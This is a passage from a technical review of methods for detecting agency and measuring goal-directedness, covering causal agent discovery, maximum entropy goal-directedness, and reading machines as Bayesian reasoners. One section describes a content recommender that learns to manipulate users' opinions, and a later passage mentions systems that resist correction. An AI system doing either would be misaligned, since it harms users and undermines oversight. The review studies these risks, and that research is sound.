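| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

If the experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, the two values swap and the mouse starts going left. Going right is still better as long as q stays above 0.5, so a mouse that always takes the better option doesn't change its policy if q falls only to 0.6. An experimenter who tried only this weaker intervention would wrongly class the mouse as a device.

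A less rational mouse might be easier to detect. Suppose it goes right more often when the advantage of going right is larger. Then it will go right less often when that advantage shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10, and even the weak intervention will show that it responds to the cheese.

Small changes are also hard for the mouse to notice. Suppose q falls to 0.4, which makes left the better choice. A mouse that keeps going right still gets the cheese 45 per cent of the time. It would need about 400 trials for that rate to be two standard errors below 50 per cent.

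The last row of the table shows why the experimenter should change one rule at a time. Reversing both the ice and the cheese leaves the best choice unchanged, so someone who did both at once would see no response.

### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of experiment into a general procedure called leave-one-out discovery. To find out whether W directly affects V, the experimenter fixes every other variable by intervention, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, or 30 pairs for the six variables in the mouse example.

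For a mouse that wants cheese, this gives seven arrows. Two connect the ordinary variables, three connect the rules to what they govern, and two lead to the policy, one from the rule for the ice and one from the rule for the cheese. The last two are missing for the clockwork mouse that always goes right.

The arrows into the policy show that the mouse adapts, but not what it is after. It responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, although it presumably cares about the ice only because slipping may cost it the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out certain arrows as terminal. An arrow from the rule for W to the rule for V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

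- The rule for V still responds to the rule for W when W no longer affects anything further along.
- The rule for V stops responding to the rule for W when V no longer affects anything further along.

The experimenter checks both conditions with further interventions that the system can learn about. To check the arrow from the ice to the policy, the experimenter sets q to 0.5, so that the mouse is equally likely to find cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will then ignore changes in the ice, so the arrow fails the first condition. This means the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese.

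The arrow from the cheese to the policy meets the first condition because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model. To check the second, the experimenter sets p to 0.5, so that the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care where the cheese is, so its policy stops responding to the cheese's location, which meets the second condition and makes the arrow terminal.

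The second condition excludes responses that have nothing to do with outcomes. Suppose the experimenter warms the floor to make it less slippery, and the warmth makes a clockwork mouse veer left. The mouse's rule responds to the change in the floor, but it would still respond if the mouse's movements didn't affect where it ended up, so the arrow is not terminal.

Kenton and colleagues then label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its rule, and a utility if one leads out of its rule. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the position is neither. The labels depend on which variables the modeller included.

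This procedure can reveal a goal that nobody suspected. If the right-hand square were also warm and the mouse liked warmth, the mouse would keep responding to the ice even when the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position. The arrow from the ice would therefore be terminal, and the experimenter would label the mouse's position as a second utility.

### A recommender that adapts to its users

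Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a proposed safety measure for content recommenders. A recommender rewarded for clicks may push its users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. The proposal looks safe in an ordinary diagram of decisions and utilities.

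The diagram does not show where the user model comes from. Developers commonly build one from data on how past users behaved. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, these data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and, in turn, the recommender's policy. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on people. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a model built in a different way, to which this objection would not apply. The original diagram fits both versions, so distinguishing them requires a diagram that includes the rules.

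### The correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that under five assumptions their procedure recovers exactly the right decisions and utilities, and assigns them to the right agents. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions affect its own utilities, and its decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents.
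2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds with a policy that maximises its expected utility in every situation.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same fixed order.
4. Only decisions have rules with terminal arrows leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The mouse example illustrates the proof. Under the fifth assumption, the experimenter can remove the ice completely and make the cheese always appear on the right, or always on the left. Under the second assumption, the mouse goes right in the first case and left in the second. An intervention this strong always detects an agent, so the problem with q = 0.6 does not arise.

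Without the third assumption, the procedure could go wrong. With deterministic rules, there are four possible floors (the mouse goes where it chose, the opposite way, always left or always right) and four possible cheese rules (cheese on the right, on the left, everywhere or nowhere). In 12 of the 16 combinations, the mouse's choice doesn't affect whether it gets cheese. If it chose on a whim in those cases, the experimenter could mistake its whims for responses to the change.

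Kenton and colleagues discuss at length only what happens when the first assumption fails, and call the others more benign. The procedure treats two agents that share a utility as one. It can also miss an agent entirely. In one of their examples, A's choice affects B's utility and B's choice affects A's, so A can benefit only because B's policy responds to A's policy. Similarly, a shopkeeper might weigh goods honestly, even though customers can't check at the time, because people avoid shops known for cheating. The procedure would label both his choice and his profit as ordinary chance variables.

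The second assumption is hard to accept as benign. No animal or company responds optimally to every change in its circumstances. A mouse with a strong habit may keep turning right for weeks after the cheese has moved. A system that doesn't respond may have no goal, but it may also have failed to notice the change, or noticed it and failed to work out a better policy. An experimenter can't rule out the last two explanations by assumption, as the theorem does.

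To prove that the procedure never labels something else a decision, Kenton and colleagues rely directly on the fourth assumption, that only decisions respond in this way. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure matches game theory's definition of a decision, but it is not independent evidence that whatever passes the test is an agent.

The procedure can find a decision under much weaker assumptions than the full set. The model must include the utility or a variable on the path to it, that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and some available intervention must change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to. Kenton and colleagues warn that under these weaker conditions the procedure may mislabel other things as decisions.

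### Agents that respond almost optimally

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that shows how strong the assumption of optimal responses is. The theorem concerns an agent with a known utility function. A tester changes the agent's environment in many ways or hides some of its observations, and tells the agent each time what has changed. The agent's regret is the utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

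In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The tester sets this variable to 1 with probability α and watches how the agent's choices change as α rises. Suppose, to add numbers, that the first treatment cures 80 per cent of patients when the variable is 1 and nobody otherwise, while the second cures 40 per cent when it is 0 and nobody otherwise. The treatments are equally good when 0.8α = 0.4(1 − α), which gives α = 1/3. An agent that switches at this point is acting as though the first treatment, when it works, is twice as effective as the second. An agent that believed them equally effective would switch at 1/2.

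Richens and Everitt use this method to find one probability after another. They prove that, with rare exceptions, if an agent has zero regret under every intervention, its choices are enough to recover the exact causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximately right, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Levine adds that the theorem does not show whether the agent represents this model internally, or in what form.

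A system that satisfied the second assumption of Kenton and colleagues would thus need very extensive causal knowledge of its surroundings. A mouse could plausibly have such knowledge of a corridor with three squares, but not of a house. Because the error is proportional, a test of this kind might tolerate small mistakes, but the result doesn't transfer directly. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not alter the environmental variables that affect its utility, while the mouse's choice alters its position.

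### The cost of the experiments

The procedure needs a great many experiments. A model with ten ordinary variables has 20 variables once the rules are included, which gives 380 ordered pairs. If each variable had only two settings, there would be 2^18 ways to fix the other variables for each pair, or nearly 100 million comparisons. Rules have many more than two settings. A two-valued variable with three two-valued causes can depend on them in 256 deterministic ways, and with five causes the number exceeds four billion. The system also needs time to learn after each rule change before the experimenter can measure its new policy.

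Negative verdicts require most of this work, because the experimenter can draw an arrow as soon as one comparison shows a difference but can rule it out only after trying every setting. A single well-chosen intervention may be enough to show that the mouse adapts to the cheese, but nobody could complete the search needed to show that a complicated system adapts to nothing. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient discovery methods exist, though these usually require further assumptions.

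Richens and Everitt let their tester read the agent's exact policy as often as necessary. A real experimenter sees only individual actions, so the test would take more experiments. Levine lists as an open problem how many it would take to recover the agent's causal model from sampled actions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* calls the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues theoretical rather than practical. Their examples support this, because they derive each diagram by reasoning about a system whose workings they already know. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for DeepMind's website, says the procedure "can help assess whether a system contains an agent". The full paper adds the qualification "in principle and under some assumptions". It also suggests using the experiments as thought experiments to check a diagram, or running them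 in software simulations, where they take few resources.

### A more flexible definition

A recent extension, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), redefines agency relative to a chosen utility function and standard of rationality. A rule counts as an agent if it responds rationally, by that standard, to every setting of the other rules. The main standard is the best response, which means picking a policy with the highest expected utility given everything else, but the definition allows others. This at least makes the assumption of optimal responses explicit and lets researchers replace it with a weaker one.

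Jørgensen and colleagues also stop treating utilities as variables in the diagram. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each had its own utility variable, the two variables would be linked by logic, not causation, and a causal diagram can't properly represent a logical link. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat a utility as a function of the ordinary variables, in this case the number of bicycles.

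This freedom brings back the problem of empty goals. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy is a best response, so every rule in every model counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point this out, and note that describing a rule this way leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other rules.

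The newer definition excludes the clockwork mouse that always goes right. Taken literally, it still admits the one that veers left on a warm floor, because that mouse's behaviour varies and any behaviour is optimal under a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues would exclude this mouse because it still responds to the floor when its choices have no effect. The newer definition therefore needs a similar check or a limit on which utility functions are allowed.

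## Whether the verdict is a matter of degree

The Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues gives the probability that a system belongs to one of two classes. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer for each variable in a diagram. Other researchers calculate a score for how strongly a policy pursues a goal. People easily confuse these outputs, partly because a probability and a score can both be numbers between 0 and 1.

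### Credence, class and degree

On the Bayesian test, a system that takes ten straight steps to a goal gets a posterior of 0.87 for "agent". The posterior is a credence, a measure of how confident the observer should be that the system is an agent, not of how much of an agent it is. Similarly, a vet who is 87 per cent sure that a mouse is pregnant doesn't think it is 87 per cent pregnant. If the system keeps going straight for a hundred steps, the posterior rises to 0.998, although nothing about the system has changed.

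More evidence usually pushes a credence towards 0 or 1, while an estimate of a degree approaches the system's actual value. Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese on 600 trials out of 1,000. The results favour a 60% chance of heading for the cheese over a 50% chance by about 20 nats, or more than 500 million to one. We can be practically certain that this mouse favours the cheese, but only slightly. Another mouse has headed for the cheese on all three of its trials. It may always do so, but the results favour that hypothesis over a 50% chance by only eight to one.

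### What a yes or no leaves out

In Kenton and colleagues' procedure, any difference in the policy, however small, is enough for an arrow. Imagine three mice that go right on 90 per cent of trials while the cheese is usually on the right. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the first mouse starts going left on 90 per cent of trials. The second does the same, but only if the cheese is on the left in every trial. The third now goes right on 89 per cent of trials. As long as these responses vanish when the mouse's choice has no effect, the procedure gives all three mice the same verdict, that the choice is a decision and the cheese is its utility.

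The correctness theorem assumes optimal responses, so it does not allow for degrees of agency. Yet Kenton and colleagues write that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others.

In practice, the yes-or-no verdict also depends on a statistical cut-off and on the number of trials. If the cut-off is a difference of two standard errors, an experimenter needs about 7,500 trials for each position of the cheese to show that the third mouse has changed its habits. Someone who runs 100 trials will probably find no response, and someone who runs 100,000 will find a clear one.

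### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Following Dennett, they treat a policy as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues that function. They therefore need a model of how a policy pursuing the function would behave, including one that pursues it badly.

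To build it, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. Many policies may attain the same level, so at each level they pick the least committal one, which chooses as randomly as it can while still attaining that level. Entropy is the standard measure of this randomness. From the resulting family they take the policy that best predicts the observed one, and they subtract the accuracy of pure guessing:

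MEG = max E[ln(model's probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of options, E is the average over what the observed policy does, and the maximum is over the family. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

For a single decision, the least committal policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Unlike an ε-greedy agent, an agent following such a policy makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

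Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right, with equal probability, and heads for it 90 per cent of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8. The least committal policy with that expected utility also heads for the cheese 90 per cent of the time (β = ln 3), and no policy predicts the mouse better. It assigns the mouse's choices an average log probability of 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with −0.693 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.37 nats. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

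| Heads for the cheese | Score in nats | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 3% |
| 75% | 0.13 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 53% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 100% |

The score is not proportional to success. A mouse that gets the cheese 75 per cent of the time is halfway between guessing and perfection, but it scores less than a fifth of the maximum. To score half the maximum, it must succeed about 89 per cent of the time. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, on which 0 is random performance and 1 is the best an agent could do with its capabilities. If that scale is proportional to performance, a mouse that could succeed every time but does so only 75 per cent of the time scores 0.5. Describing an agent as "half goal-directed" therefore means little unless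 the scale is specified.

### How to read the score

A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.37, but with β = −ln 3. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because their score measures how unlikely a policy's results are to be accidental, and such consistent avoidance is not accidental. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

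The maximum MEG score grows with the number of decisions. A perfect choice between two options scores 0.69 nats, but the mouse that chooses the cheese only six times in ten scores about 2 nats over a hundred choices. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task provides more evidence. Raw scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

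The score also compares the goal only with chance, not with a device hypothesis. A clockwork mouse that always goes right gets the full 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, and 0 if the cheese changes sides at random. A full score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour perfectly, but not whether a simple rule would predict it just as well.

MEG handles empty goals. If every outcome has the same utility, all policies attain the same expected utility, and the least committal of them is random guessing. Every policy therefore scores 0, whereas the best-response definition counted every rule as an agent for such a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that no policy can be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence.

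Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are not satisfied with this. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, where walking at random is as good a strategy as any. They concede in a footnote that the mouse's MEG is 0, but point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the result here depends on how one formalises "affecting" the utility. If the utility depends only on reaching the black hole, MEG is again 0, because all policies do equally well.

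A score of 0 is ambiguous. A mouse may score 0 because it wanders about even when cheese is available, or because it never had a chance to show what it wants. Only the first case is evidence of indifference. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

MEG also makes it hard to tell means from ends. In the icy corridor, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a policy scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. The mouse therefore appears at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese, although under the causal test it valued its position only as a means. The theorem also means that a tester need not wait for distant outcomes. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow,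 a goal for next week will show up as a goal for tomorrow.

### When nobody knows the goal

If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. For a mouse that may care about cheese in some way, the class effectively contains three functions, which correspond to wanting cheese, avoiding it and being indifferent to it.

MEG takes the maximum over a class of candidate goals, so adding a goal can never lower the score. The Bayesian test can penalise added goals, because each one takes prior weight from the others. MEG has no such penalty for picking a goal after seeing the behaviour, so its users must keep the class narrow. If the class includes every utility function over the system's own actions, all deterministic policies get the maximum score.

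To compute the score for a known goal, a program adjusts β, raising it when the observed policy achieves more utility than the model does and lowering it when the policy achieves less. There is only one peak, so this method reliably finds it. For an unknown goal, a neural network represents the utility function, and the program adjusts the network as well. That search can get stuck, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the score.

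MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes the agent upwards. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

The first experiment used policies with different error rates. The score for the true reward was 2.4 nats at an error rate of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5, and less than 0.01 at 0.7 and above. When the goal was unknown, the scores at error rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

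An optimal policy for the same task scored 37.8, so even the lowest error rate removed almost all of the score for the true reward. This surprisingly steep fall probably happened because the policies in the experiment were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else, while in the model, an agent avoids the mistakes that lose the most reward. A system can therefore choose well most of the time and still lose most of its score if its errors follow a different pattern from the model's.

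In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, and scored an optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | True reward known | Goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They report that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, though it rises again at the last step. They explain that more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When the goal is unknown, the score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. If the class includes the true reward, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the true-reward score. In the first row it is lower,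 so either the network couldn't represent the true reward or the search failed to find it.

Rajcic and Søgaard regard this kind of ambiguity, such as whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese right now, as a basic obstacle. In CliffWorld, the narrow goal scores higher although the experimenters computed the policy for the wide one. The narrow goal predicts the behaviour in that grid better. It would fail if someone blocked the nearest squares and the agent went to the others, but MEG covers only the conditions tested. For the same reason, two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the world.

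### Being good for many goals

Xu and Rivera start from another idea, that a goal-directed policy should be a good one for many possible goals. Their ratio therefore divides a policy's likelihood under random rewards by its likelihood under random actions. It ranges from 0 to infinity, and 1 is neutral. With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10 (about a million) deterministic policies, all equally likely if actions are picked at random. If solving for random rewards produces a particular policy once in 10,000 draws, its ratio is about 105.

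With equal priors, the ratio is formally the odds that the policy came from random rewards, so a ratio of 6.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.87. But we already know the policy completely, so a longer record of its behaviour couldn't change these odds. In that respect the ratio behaves like a degree of goal-directedness, provided we accept that goal-directedness consists in being good for many goals.

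MEG can move in the opposite direction from Xu and Rivera's measure. In CliffWorld, achieving a goal added less to a policy's MEG score when many policies could achieve it. Xu and Rivera's measure gives a policy a higher score for every additional reward function for which it is optimal, however easy that reward is to obtain.

Xu and Rivera added a third procedure, which favours simple goals by putting rewards on only some states or transitions. Dividing a policy's likelihood under this procedure by its likelihood under ordinary random rewards shows whether an already coherent policy suits simple goals in particular. Their classifiers made this distinction well in the Taxi game but not in the small random worlds. In Taxi, Xu and Rivera also took policies trained on the game's real task and randomly changed about half of the actions that left the cab where it was, so that it moved instead.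 A classifier that compared reward-trained with random policies rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, probably because it had learned to detect movement.

Xu and Rivera then tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their internal activations, and it put the three kinds in the right order on a second set of problems. They report an accuracy of over 70 per cent for the copies with full feedback. These results show that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace in this model, but they are much weaker evidence about goals, because all the copies were learning to predict the same kind of text.

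Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and asked another classifier to infer the task from the weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that a network doesn't encode its goal directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal. But this doesn't refute the result with activations, because their experiment used raw weights and sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense.

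Xu and Rivera compare their ratio with an earlier proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, which measures degree in bits. For each goal, Kosoy's measure takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the observed policy and subtracts the length of the goal's description. The policy's score is the largest difference across all goals. If the shortest program for one goal is 1,000 bits long and the goal's description is 100, the policy scores at least 900. A random policy scores almost zero, and an ideal planner's score is infinite. The drawback is that calculating the score requires a search over all possible goals.

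### The case for a threshold

A threshold can turn a MEG score into a verdict of agent or mechanism, but the choice of threshold needs a justification. Zero, which seems the natural choice, would count almost everything with the slightest bias as an agent, since even a mouse that heads for the cheese 51 per cent of the time scores 0.0002.

A better argument is that some questions of degree make no sense until a system meets certain conditions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates agenthood (whether there is an agent at all) from agency (how much difference its actions make). Agenthood requires a stable distinction between inside and outside, and actions that are well-defined variables. Agency is measured by channel capacity, the most information that a choice of action can carry into the later state of the surroundings. For the mouse in the corridor, this is 0.13 nats with ice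 and 0.69 without. A system with only one possible action gets 0, however active it is. Channel capacity measures the mouse's degree of control, which doesn't depend on what the mouse wants.

Other authors set the minimum higher. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and pursue that goal adaptively. A system that fails any one of these conditions has no agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes its minimum as "a floor, not a score", and allows degrees of agency above it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* offers a threshold that can rule agency out but cannot establish it.

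The case for a yes-or-no verdict is convincing for a condition such as having more than one possible action, which a system either meets or doesn't. It is weaker for goals and adaptation, because these come in degrees. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets a minimum of five elements but accepts partial versions of them, so someone still has to decide how partial an element can be before it counts as absent.

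### The case for a spectrum

MacDermott and colleagues argue that a continuous measure suits Dennett's view better than a yes-or-no test. If calling something an agent is justified by how well doing so predicts its behaviour, and predictions can improve by any amount, there is no obvious point at which agency begins. A score also distinguishes between the three mice, which all received the same label from the causal test.

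A single scale may still be too simple. *A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects both counting components and placing systems on one continuum, because conditions such as self-maintenance and anticipation can occur separately. It proposes a partial order of thresholds, which further evidence can overturn. In a partial order, some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Suppose one mouse heads for the cheese 95 per cent of the time but takes months to notice that someone has moved it, while another heads for it 70 per cent of the time but notices within a day. Neither is more of an agent than the other, but both rank above a mouse that is slower and less accurate than both.

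The tests themselves support this view, because their results can conflict in the same way. The clockwork mouse gets the highest possible MEG when the cheese is always on the right, but fails the causal test. A mouse that hardly favours the cheese, but changes its behaviour slightly whenever someone moves the cheese, passes the causal test with a MEG close to 0. Averaging a mouse's two results would hide how it did on each test.

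### Choosing a cut-off

People sometimes have to make a yes-or-no decision anyway, such as whether a system needs extra safety checks. If the verdict is a credence that the system is an agent, the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an agent is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the checks are worthwhile whenever the probability of an agent is above 0.1.

If agency is a matter of degree, a middling score means that a system is somewhat agentic, rather than that its status is in doubt, so a cut-off needs a different justification. A safety team would have to show that the score predicts something the team cares about, such as whether systems above a certain value resist correction. Otherwise the cut-off is arbitrary, and small modelling choices can determine which systems pass. For example, with a cut-off of 20 nats in CliffWorld, the optimal policies for goals of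 one and two squares pass when measured against the true reward, and those for three and four squares fail. All four pass if the goal is treated as unknown.

A gap in the scores would be another good reason to draw a line between agents and mechanisms. If most systems scored either very high or very low, any cut-off in between would sort nearly all of them the same way. Xu and Rivera mention that their classifier's outputs might cluster near 0 and 1, but they treat this as a numerical problem. Such a gap in their experiments would be weak evidence for a line, since they made the two groups of policies themselves. Better evidence would come from scoring a broad sample of animals, machines and programs that nobody had sorted beforehand.

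## Internal states: when a physical system can be read as a reasoner or planner

The tests described so far don't examine the system's internal states. If we can observe those states, we can also look for ones that behave like beliefs. A person who expects rain becomes less confident on seeing a clear sky, and Bayes' rule specifies by how much. If a machine's internal states stand for beliefs, they should change in the same way when new information arrives.

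*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) turned this idea into a definition. The definition starts with a machine, which is any system with a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule, possibly random, for how each input changes the state. The observer then adds an interpretation map and a model. The map assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for something outside the machine that it has no direct access to. The model describes how this hidden thing produces the inputs.

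The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs follow Bayes' rule whenever the state changes. Suppose input s can take the machine from state y to state y′. Then, for every hypothesis h about the hidden thing, we need

belief in h at y′ = (belief in h at y) × (probability of s if h is true) / (overall probability of s at y).

Virgo and colleagues call a machine together with a consistent interpretation a reasoner.

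### A counter of coin flips

One of their examples is a counter that adds 1 for each heads and subtracts 1 for each tails. Its state is a single whole number k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the flips come from one of two bent coins. One lands heads 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and nobody swaps them. We can then read each state as a degree of belief that the coin is the one that favours heads:

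| State k | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The belief assigned to state k is 3^k / (1 + 3^k). (The paper prints a different formula, but its two probabilities add up to a half instead of 1.) To check one step, suppose the counter is at 1, where the belief is 0.75, and the next flip is heads. Bayes' rule gives (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.90, which is the belief assigned to state 2. After tails it gives 0.50, the belief assigned to state 0. Every other step works too, because each heads multiplies the odds by three and each tails divides them by three.

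The counter itself only adds and subtracts. The multiplication happens in the map, which the observer supplies.

Not every map from states to beliefs works. Suppose the two candidates are a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and we assign state 0 a belief of 0.50 in the bent coin. After one heads and one tails, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.43, but the counter has returned to state 0, which is supposed to mean 0.50. After another heads and tails, the belief should be 0.36, but the counter is again at 0. Unless the belief is certain from the start, no other choice of numbers helps, because the same state would have to stand for several beliefs. This counter can only distinguish coins that are mirror images of each other.

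A machine that remembers more can be interpreted in more ways. In another of their examples, a machine keeps separate counts of heads and tails, both starting at 1. We can read it as estimating a coin's bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. After three heads and one tails, the counts are 4 and 2, and the expected chance of heads is 4/6, or about 0.67. The counts also differ by 2, so we can equally read this state as being 90 per cent sure that the coin is the heads-favouring one from the first example. A third consistent reading assumes that the candidate coins favour one side by 90 to 10 instead of 75 to 25, which gives a belief of about 0.99 that the coin favours heads.

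Virgo and colleagues stress that nobody can choose between such readings by studying the machine's internal workings. They leave open whether wider facts could settle the matter, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

### What consistency rules out

Now consider a simpler device, a light that shows only the result of the last flip. Someone picks one of the two bent coins at random and keeps flipping it. Whenever the light shows heads, there is a 0.75 chance that the coin is the heads-favouring one. A map that assigns this belief to the heads state correctly describes how the light correlates with the coin, but it fails because the state doesn't update as the belief should. If the next flip is also heads, the light doesn't change, whereas Bayes' rule requires the belief to rise to 0.90.

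The same light passes if someone picks a new coin at random before each flip and the belief is about the coin just flipped. Earlier flips are then irrelevant, and 0.75 is the right belief whenever the light shows heads. Virgo and colleagues' general definition covers cases like this, where the model also includes a rule for how the hidden state changes from one step to the next. Engineers call this kind of continual updating Bayesian filtering.

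Another, stranger reading is that the light shows a belief about whether a coin has two heads or two tails, with "heads" standing for certainty that it has two heads. Given that belief, tails is impossible. Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an impossible event, so the definition allows anything, including a switch to certainty that the coin has two tails. Virgo and colleagues describe a similar machine with a third state for being undecided. They note that stricter definitions could rule out such switches, for example by leaving the belief undefined after an impossible input.

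Random behaviour can rule out every interesting interpretation of a machine. Suppose any input can take the machine from any state to any other. For a given starting state and an input the model allows, Bayes' rule gives only one posterior. Since that input could lead to any state, every state must carry the same belief. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial, and every machine has one.

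Their proof depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A coin counter might work perfectly except for a one-in-a-billion chance, at every step, of jumping to a random number. If it can jump to any number, it has only trivial interpretations, although its owner would probably never notice the fault. This is a serious limitation for a test of physical systems, which are rarely free of noise. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions could be written for approximate inference, but their own definition requires inference to be exact.

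### Consistent but false beliefs

The definition does not depend on what actually produces the inputs. Suppose we connect the machine with two counts to a source that strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 100 inputs, the expected chance of heads is 0.5, as it was at the start, but the standard deviation of the belief has fallen from 0.29 to 0.05. On the coin reading, the machine has become confident that it is watching a nearly fair coin, although anyone who saw the pattern could predict the next result with certainty. Every update was correct given the model, but the model assumes independent flips, so no number of inputs can lead the machine to detect the alternation.

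Virgo and colleagues allow this deliberately. A system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences are wrong, and we would not want to say that it has stopped reasoning, since people and animals also have false beliefs. The Bayesian test scored a system with a wrong map hardly better than guessing, whereas an interpretation map could attribute that wrong map to the system as its belief.

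But this means the test can't show that a belief is about anything in the machine's surroundings. If we connect the coin counter to a dripping tap, with long gaps between drips counting as heads and short gaps as tails, we can still consistently read its states as the same beliefs about coins.

### Adding goals

A coin counter doesn't do anything with its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended the approach to machines that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of a decision problem in which one can't see the full state of the world. It has five parts:

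- a set of hidden states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a set of sensor values, which are all that the decision-maker observes;
- the probability of each next hidden state and sensor value, given the current hidden state and the action;
- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action.

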